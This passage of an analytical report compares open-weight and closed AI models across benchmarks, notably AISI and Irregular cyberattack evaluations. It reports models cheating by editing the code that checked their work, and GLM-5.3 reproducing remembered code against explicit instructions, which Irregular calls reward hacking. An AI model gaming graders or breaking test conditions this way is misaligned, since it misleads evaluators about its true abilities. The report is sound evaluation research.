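| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Agentic | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 1.65 |

On FrontierScience, GPT-5.5's odds were 79 to 21, or 3.76, and V4 Pro's were 74 to 26, or 2.85. The logarithms of these odds are 1.32 and 1.05, and they differ by 0.28 when subtracted before rounding. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.3 times V4 Pro's on FrontierScience and 5.2 times V4 Pro's on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking exercises. The table leaves out three mathematics tests on which both models scored 96% or more. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on one of them, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

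The three agentic tests are not the three with the largest gaps, which suggests that V4 Pro's weakness is not agentic work as such. SWE-bench Verified, on which the model repairs real software, has nearly the smallest gap. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the model works out a rule from a few examples, has about the same gap as PortBench. The average gap is larger for the agentic tests (1.19 against 0.92), but replacing one test can change an average of three a great deal.

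Sampling error makes some of these gaps very uncertain. In July CAISI published the scores with a decimal place and standard errors. Using these more precise scores reduces the gap on GPQA Diamond from 0.98 to 0.81, with a standard error of about 0.4 if the two models' errors are independent. The gap is 1.52 on PortBench, with a standard error of about 0.27, and 0.42 on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard error of about 0.19. Both are agentic coding tests, and the difference between their gaps is too large to be chance.

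Unlike the other benchmarks, PortBench scores the share of test cases passed, so an average of 44% could come from programs that each pass about half their tests or from a mix of perfect ports and failures. Its log-odds therefore only rescale the score and do not measure the odds of finishing a job. V4 Pro trailed by 34 points even though partial credit reduces the effect of compounding errors. A program that sorts tables wrongly, for example, can still earn points for filtering them.

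Log-odds also have a limitation, because the gap between two models shrinks when a test mixes easy and hard tasks, as every test does. On CAISI's overall ability scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, or 2.65 in log-odds, which is more than the gap on any test in the table. If a test's tasks are split equally between difficulties of −4, 0 and 4 relative to the weaker model's ability, that model finds a third of them very easy, has a 50% chance on another third and almost always fails the rest. It scores 50% overall. A model with an ability 2.65 higher scores 71%, because it gains almost nothing on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. The gap between those scores is only 0.91 in log-odds. If all tasks had a difficulty of 0, the same two models would score 50% and 93%, and the gap would be the full 2.65. Two tests can therefore show different gaps in log-odds even if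 they draw on a single ability.

GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model, is a better comparison because its overall ability is about the same as V4 Pro's. CAISI chose it to compare costs because it was the only American model that did about as well on public tests at a similar price per token. If open-weight models had a particular weakness on agent tasks, V4 Pro should match GPT-5.4 mini on knowledge questions but trail it on agent tasks. Instead, V4 Pro was three points ahead on PortBench, one point ahead on SWE-bench Verified and level on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Its results are therefore what one would expect of any weaker model, open or closed. However, small closed models may be poor agents for reasons such as their size, and V4 Pro could be a poor agent for a different reason.

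GPT-5's earlier scores help show which tests account for the eight-month gap. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro share four tests, and V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all of them, by three points on GPQA, four and five on the mathematics tests, and 11 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI may have changed some settings between the reports, but if the scores are even roughly comparable, V4 Pro must resemble GPT-5 overall because of its results on the other tests, which include ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking exercises.

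CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, follow a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 was then 19 days old.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, from February, which implies a lag of at least four months on that test. GLM-5.2 also scored no better on PortBench than V4 Pro had in April, although the errors of about five points could hide a small improvement. The first three rows, in which GLM-5.2 is ahead, are of little use for estimating its lag because both models score close to the maximum.

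CAISI and its British counterpart have since tested Kimi K3 together, but only on cyberattack tasks, because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements allow a direct estimate of how far open-weight models lag on agent tasks, at least for 2024 and 2025. In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks and gave no credit to runs in which the model cheated, for instance by editing the program that checked its work. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading closed models of late 2024.

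The table below applies the method of timing each level to METR's figures. In each row, the shorter lag is measured from the release of the closed model that scored just above the open-weight one, and the longer lag from the release of the closed model that scored just below it.

| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Closed model just below | Closed model just above | Lag in months |
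|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9 to 35) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 | o1-preview, 22 | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14 to 51) | o1-preview, 22 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 29 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13 to 64) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 29 | o1, 39 | 5.7 to 7.2 |

These lags are no longer than those on static tests at the time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several tests from that period, including competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, into one score. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on that score, whereas DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview on METR's tasks after 4.3 months. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to establish that the lag on agent tasks was shorter, but the results give no evidence that it was longer.

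Qwen2.5-72B seems to be an exception. Cloutier and colleagues found that it performed close to GPT-4o, then four months old, on an earlier set of mostly static tests. But its METR horizon was only 5.2 minutes, slightly below that of the original GPT-4, then 18 months old.

The scale itself explains much of this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes of working time, so a small difference in ability can change a model's horizon a lot. By this analysis, GPT-4o's horizon of nine minutes is not very different from Qwen's five. METR also had trouble running Qwen2.5-72B with enough tokens, and thinks it was the only one of the six models that would have gained substantially from more.

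Fithian's result also weakens Mozilla's finding that open-weight time horizons double faster than closed ones. From Qwen2-72B in June 2024 to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the best open-weight horizon that METR measured rose from two minutes to 27, almost entirely within the flat stretch. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than one from three minutes to 30.

METR also estimates each model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. This was 3.8 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528, shorter than the 5.3 minutes for the older DeepSeek-V3-0324. If V3-0324 counts as the best open-weight model in late May 2025, it again fell between the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the lag at 80% reliability was the same 5.7 to 7.2 months as at 50%.

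*louismegatron's shortform* uses METR's data, including those for Kimi K2 Thinking, to argue that Chinese models can match closed models by trying each task twice, at a lower total cost. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 51% with two attempts. But the models METR tested tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. If a model always fails a third of the tasks, no number of attempts will take it past 67%. The user also has to be able to tell which attempt worked.

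By May 2026 METR had still added no newer open-weight model to its public log. Adding one takes extra work, because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. The measurements are also becoming less informative for the most capable models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

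### Recall and hard mathematics

Static tests vary at least as much as agentic tests do, partly because they depend on different phases of training. Some mainly require recall. SimpleQA Verified, one of the tests behind Kimi K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, asks short factual questions. Any large model will learn a fact that appears in thousands of documents. But a vast number of facts appear only a handful of times, such as the year a minor bridge opened, and a model's weights can store only some of them. A larger model can store more and tends to need fewer repetitions to learn each one. Reasoning for longer helps little, since a model can't deduce the year a bridge opened.

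The CAISI figures from 2025 fit this account. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 both have 671 billion parameters and came out seven months apart. They scored 82.7% and 82.2% on MMMLU. Over the same period, DeepSeek's score rose from 25.4% to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.7% to 40.0% on Cybench. The larger version of gpt-oss has only about 120 billion parameters, which would explain why it did so badly on the knowledge tests. Because these tests are multiple-choice, a model can sometimes reason its way to an answer it does not remember, so they probably understate how much recall depends on size.

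If recall depends mainly on size, an open-weight developer can catch up by training a larger model, and how long it lags will depend on when it can afford to train one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, but scaling01 cites estimates of about three trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and a rumour of ten trillion for Claude Mythos. If the rumour is right, open-weight models could trail Mythos on obscure facts for longer than they trail it on coding. An agent that can search the web needs to remember fewer such facts, so poor recall should hurt a model's performance less on many office jobs than on a closed-book test.

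Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much size and post-training each contribute. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 has a 700-billion-parameter base, a quarter of Kimi K3's size, and owes its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the two models are practically tied on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. In tests by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, GLM-5.3 scored 11.0% on long finance tasks, twice Kimi K3's 5.5%. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead on everyday questions graded by professionals, with a rating of 1,077 against 1,067, a difference within the margin of error.

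Mathematics has both the shortest lag and one of the longest. On competition problems for school students, GLM-5.2 scored at least as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's three tests. FrontierMath is much harder and includes some research-level problems. scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro there, and GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old, so the lag was at least seven months on a test of pure reasoning. Part of that gap may come from the unusually large amount of computing power that OpenAI's Pro models use on each answer.

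In coding, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier. scaling01 puts it level with Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, at writing the small programs that make graphics chips run AI models efficiently. Kimi K3 also ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, which tests web page design. Readers of Moonshot AI's own results would not have seen the model's weakness in mathematics, because only three of the 35 tests covered reasoning and knowledge, while 20 covered coding or agentic work and 12 covered vision. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

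### Office work and coding in late 2026

The clearest recent evidence for a longer agentic lag comes from long office tasks. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* include three sets of these tasks, called DAYJOB, which cover finance, healthcare and tax. The tax set has 50 professional assignments and 1,789 files in total. The agent must go through a client's records, notice problems the client has missed and complete the work. Another test, sudo L7, has 60 programming tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement, including about when not to release working code. The table shows selected scores in per cent, and a dash means that Surge AI lists no score.

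| Model | Weights | Finance | Healthcare | Tax | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 42.5 | 48.3 | 9.2 | 45.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 37.3 | 28.4 | 4.8 | 31.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 36.5 | 31.2 | 9.6 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 30.5 | 23.6 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 18.3 | 11.2 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 17.0 | – | – | 16.7 |
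| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 12.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 11.8 | 4.4 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 11.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and beat GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. But both closed models scored about twice as high as Kimi on the finance tasks and on sudo L7. If one ability determined every score, a model that is ahead on one test should not be far behind on another, however sharply scores on either test rise with ability. Anthropic's specialism in coding cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appears with OpenAI's model.

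The finance scores also put Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days, or 4.9 months, behind closed models at release, compared with 64 days, or 2.1 months, on the Progress Index. The oldest closed model that beats Kimi on Surge AI's list is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. An earlier closed model missing from the list may have reached Kimi's score, which would make the finance lag longer. But Fable 5 is only 1.3 points ahead. If that lead is due to chance, the first closed model truly ahead of Kimi could be a newer one, and the lag would be shorter.

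Open-weight models do not seem to be falling further behind on this test. Moonshot AI's score rose from 5.5% with Kimi K3 to 17.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3.5-fold increase in the odds of success. Anthropic's odds rose 3.3-fold from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5.

Surge AI's marking method contributes to the large gaps in points. An attempt at a tax assignment passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. If an assignment had 20 criteria, an agent could miss only one. An agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time would then pass 39% of its attempts, and one that meets each 80% of the time would pass 7%. On PortBench, the same two agents would score 90% and 80%. The tax scores are also so low that luck matters. All but one of the scores on Surge AI's tax list are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that most models made five attempts at each of the 50 assignments. GLM-5.3's 0.4% would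 then be a single success in 250 attempts.

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier on tasks from the same company that need only one reply. Surge AI asked doctors, lawyers and engineers to grade answers to everyday questions. Kimi K3 was rated 1,077, against 1,055 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,027 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the finance tasks, though, Opus 5 scored 23.8%, more than four times Kimi K3's score. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, was rated even higher than Kimi K3, at 1,091, but scored 0.3% on the finance tasks. So a closed model can also answer questions well and do office work poorly.

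The closed models also differ widely from one another. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models on the Intelligence Index when OpenAI released it in July. GLM-5.3, announced a month later, equalled it in healthcare and came within a point in finance, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat it in both. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored well above all three in June. On these office tasks, open-weight models were hardly behind OpenAI in the summer of 2026 but well behind Anthropic.

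Coding results depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat Gemini 4 Argon on sudo L7, and in Amazon's comparison it beat Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE. Scores can also differ widely between two versions of the same test. According to eWeek, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. A closed model could therefore lead GLM-5.3 by at most 12 points on the older version, but by more than 70 on the newer one.

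The main evidence against a longer agentic lag comes from Cloutier and colleagues. They combined Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, a web research test and a simulated banking job into one score, and dated when open-weight models caught up with the first strong closed agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Both lags are shorter than the 8.5 months on reasoning tests a year earlier, but the kind of test may not explain the difference, because lags on every kind of test may have shrunk between 2025 and 2026. CAISI's results avoid this problem because they also put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 across all its tests, many of them static. The model's agentic and overall lags were therefore both about six months.

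Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on this combined agentic score. But on Surge AI's finance and healthcare tasks, Fable 5's odds of success were three to four times Kimi K3's. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. They warn that developers can raise their scores on public tests by training models in environments that closely copy the test tasks.

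## Results on short and long cyberattack tasks

Tests of science questions and office work differ in subject as well as length. Hacking exercises allow a more controlled comparison, because the UK's AISI gives the same models short and long tasks in this one field. A longer lag on the long tasks therefore can't come from a change of subject.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI published the first public results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The short tasks are 70 exercises that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or analysing software without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and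 eight require more than ten. AISI has a set of 96 tasks but used these 70 so it could compare the results with those of older models. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The long task is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on the long attack | Lag |
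|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

The clearer evidence comes from GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.6's predecessor on the long attack, so a single ability could not explain both results. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the difference either, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of experience, though eight expert tasks are too few to be sure.

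The size of the extra lag is much less certain. It equals the time between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, about two and a half months. A small shortfall on the long attack would be enough to change GLM-5.2's closest match from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5, which would add the full two and a half months to the calculated lag.

DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the pattern less well than the table suggests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark places it between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the short tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. The first closed model at V4 Pro's level could therefore have appeared five to eight months before it. If the short-task lag is near the top of that range, it is as long as the seven-month lag on the network attack.

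AISI considers its long-task comparison weaker than its short-task comparison because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, though its other networks gave broadly similar results. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not adapt the software to them. However, a much larger token limit on the short tasks did not change which closed models the open-weight models matched.

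The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One attempt with Claude therefore cost as much as about 70 with V4 Pro.

### Why GLM-5.2 stalled

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. So over the first third of the attack, its lag was no longer than on the short tasks.

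AISI gives two possible reasons for a stall like this. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep planning and acting over such a long job. The number of completed steps is consistent with either. Later steps also need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. Starting a model at step 12, with everything it would have obtained from the earlier steps, would help separate the two explanations. If GLM-5.2 then carried on easily, the length of the job would be the more likely cause.

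A single missing skill could produce the whole pattern, because a model that cannot do step 12 of an attack never reaches step 13, even if it could do that step. The same missing skill might make it fail only one or two of the 70 short tasks. Suppose an attack requires ten skills, all improving at the same steady rate, and an open-weight model is four months behind on nine of them and seven months behind on the tenth. Its lag would be about 4.3 months on a test that averages the ten skills, but seven months on an attack that requires all ten in sequence, because its weakest skill determines how far it gets. These invented numbers give nearly the same two lags as AISI found for GLM-5.2, without assuming any weakness in planning.

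Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the longer lag on the network attack as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones, even when their test scores look strong. That is possible, but a gap in one skill would produce the same lag.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on overall hacking ability, but its scores do not show GLM-5.2 falling steadily further behind as tasks get more involved. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of separate hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Claude Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build a working attack, the three scored 21%, 57% and 41%. GLM-5.2's gap with Mythos Preview was therefore larger on ExploitBench, while its gap with GPT-5.5 was smaller.

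AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so even the longer lag for GLM-5.2 in the July results was near the bottom of the earlier range. But AISI pointed out that the new open-weight models had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

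### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, before the company published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI released preliminary results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The average ExploitBench score for the leading closed models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
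|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

A full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious outcome the test records. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from less serious stages. It produced no full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. A model with a 7% chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about once in 20 tries, so Kimi K3's real success rate is probably below 7%, compared with about 49% for the leading closed models. One proposed explanation is that Kimi K3 learned from closed models' outputs, which, as The Decoder points out, would contain little advanced hacking.

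On the network attack, by contrast, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it can carry out every step at least some of the time. Its other nine attempts must have ended after about 15 steps on average, which suggests that unreliability held it back more than the lack of a particular skill.

Small differences in reliability per step add up to large differences in how often a model completes a long attack. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that completes one attack in ten would get each step right about 93% of the time, and a model that completes seven in ten would get each right about 99% of the time. At 93%, however, the average attempt would end after about 12 steps, and Kimi K3 averaged 17, which is consistent with the later steps being harder.

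These gaps don't measure the lag in months. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in mid-May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Kimi K3 was therefore at least two months behind the best closed model on this kind of task, although Mythos Preview was not on general release.

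The two agencies based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance from those models.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, also found a clear improvement on long tasks. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often got through an early stage of an attack but solved none of the challenges in the company's set of long scenarios. Kimi K3 kept track of its progress better, recovered from failed approaches and was substantially more reliable over long attacks. It still had no verified successes on a harder set called FrontierCyber. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, so a model's performance on long attacks can depend heavily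 on who trained it.

### GLM-5.3 and the choice of starting date

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August after training it specifically to find security flaws, with practice tasks in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model.

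In September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's researchers then compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models are strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's performance as close to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this skill was roughly four months. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models and favours restricting access to strong hacking abilities. However, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, based on an experiment on the Firefox browser.

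Kimi K3, which produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 were announced only a month apart. An open-weight developer can evidently close a gap in a particular skill quickly by training for it. A long lag on one hacking test may therefore reflect what the developer chose to train for, and it could disappear with the next model.

Epoch AI has estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 with a version of its capabilities index that uses only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores in October:

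| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | – | 171 |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry concluded from these figures that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models. This is longer than the four months implied by Anthropic's comparison, mostly because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. GLM-5.3 scored between closed models from March and April, so it was about four to five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, and half a month more when the weights came out. AISI also counts from an open-weight model's release, so this shorter lag is the better comparison for its July results.

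The index gives one number for all cybersecurity tests, so it cannot show whether the lag is longer on long attacks. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores depend on only a few tests, and a change of two or three points would move GLM-5.3 past GPT-5.5 or back to GPT-5.4.

Irregular's results on long scenarios are consistent with a longer lag. The company tests models on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. A model must choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once each. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex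 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular had seen closed models make the same kind of progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was already as good as GLM-5.3 on these scenarios, the lag was eight months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, about twice the lag on building exploits. But a later closed model may have been the first to complete three scenarios, so eight months is an upper limit. Completing a scenario "at least once" is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds once in many attempts counts the same as one that succeeds every time.

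### When a model remembers the answer

In separate tests, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model could have seen the original code during training. A model that remembers the original can look for what changed, which takes much less skill than finding flaws without it. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs it gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

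Irregular had not forbidden this. GLM-5.3 cheated in another set of tests, where the instructions explicitly prohibited it from writing out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the result the grader checks for by breaking a condition that the test depends on.

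Memory can have a large effect on a score, and that effect is hard to correct for afterwards. Suppose a model finds the planted flaw in 50 of 100 runs, and memory contributes to 40 of those successes. If the model would have failed all 40 without it, its success rate on unfamiliar code would be 10%. If memory only confirmed what the model had already found, the rate would still be 50%. An evaluator who checks only the final answers would report 50% in both cases, so Irregular recommends also checking the model's reasoning and actions. Cutting off internet access does not solve the problem, because the remembered code is in the model's weights.

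An inflated score can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose GLM-5.3's real skill matched that of a closed model from February, but remembered code raised its score to that of a closed model from April. In August, an analyst would calculate a lag of four months instead of six. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, and if both kinds of model benefit equally, the lag stays about the same. If open-weight models benefit more, their lag will look too short on tests that use public software and closer to its true length on a network that experts have built for the test. The measured lag could then be longer on long attacks than on short tasks, even if the true lag were the same. But the memory tests were separate from the 13 attack scenarios, so they are no reason to discount the three that GLM-5.3 completed.

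### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

The latest results cover long attacks only. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier networks. Each attempt had a budget of 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

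| Network | Starting point | Attempts per model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with basic protections | 10 | 3 complete, average step 20 of 23 | 2 complete, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside a better-protected version, with no login details | 10 | 1 complete | 0 complete, best attempt step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 12 | 0 complete | 0 complete |

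Ten attempts cannot show that the models are exactly equal. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The average number of steps is a little more informative because it uses every attempt, and it was also almost the same for the models on Doing Life.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The lag is 136 days (4.5 months) to the service release and 148 days (4.9 months) to the publication of the weights. The second figure is the relevant one for when anyone can run the model without supervision. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July, when it put the range at four to seven months.

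That calculation assumes no earlier closed model could have done as well. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity tests. If Mythos Preview could have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on these networks, the lag, counted from April, would be more than six months. AISI chose Mythos 5 because it represented the frontier of closed models in June, and there is no long record of earlier results on the new networks.

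The best closed models have improved since then, as the Zero Energy network shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run, while Mythos 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored zero. Those two zeros are little evidence of how similar Kimi and Mythos 5 are.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Faisal. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the average spending per success would be $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody is watching for the attack or responding to it, and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

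### Whether the extra lag has persisted

The longer lag on long attacks is clearest in the July study and does not appear in the December results. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.5 to 4.9 months behind on long attacks, close to GLM-5.2's four months on short ones. The extra lag therefore does not look permanent for open-weight models.

The extra lag on long tasks could still exist if the lag on short tasks has also shrunk. To find out, AISI would have to run Kimi K3.1 Pro and several closed models on its short tasks, as it did with GLM-5.2. The December comparison also used different networks from the July one, and the same model can show a different lag on networks that require other skills. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 are consistent with a lag of up to eight months on long scenarios, which is another reason to treat the December result as provisional.

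The usual pattern may be reversed for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company also measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If the reduction worked, the model could be further behind on exploit writing than on a complete 23-step attack because of its developer's decision. AISI did not test exploit writing in December.

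## Published and held-back tests

Remembered code helped GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests, and it is one form of preparation for a test. Such preparation, deliberate or accidental, is the main alternative to the explanation that open-weight models are weak agents. Most well-known knowledge tests have been public for years, while many agentic tests are new or secret. If preparation explains the different margins, open-weight models should trail by more on held-back tests, whose tasks the evaluator keeps secret, than on published ones, whether or not the tests are agentic.

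### Seventeen tests compared

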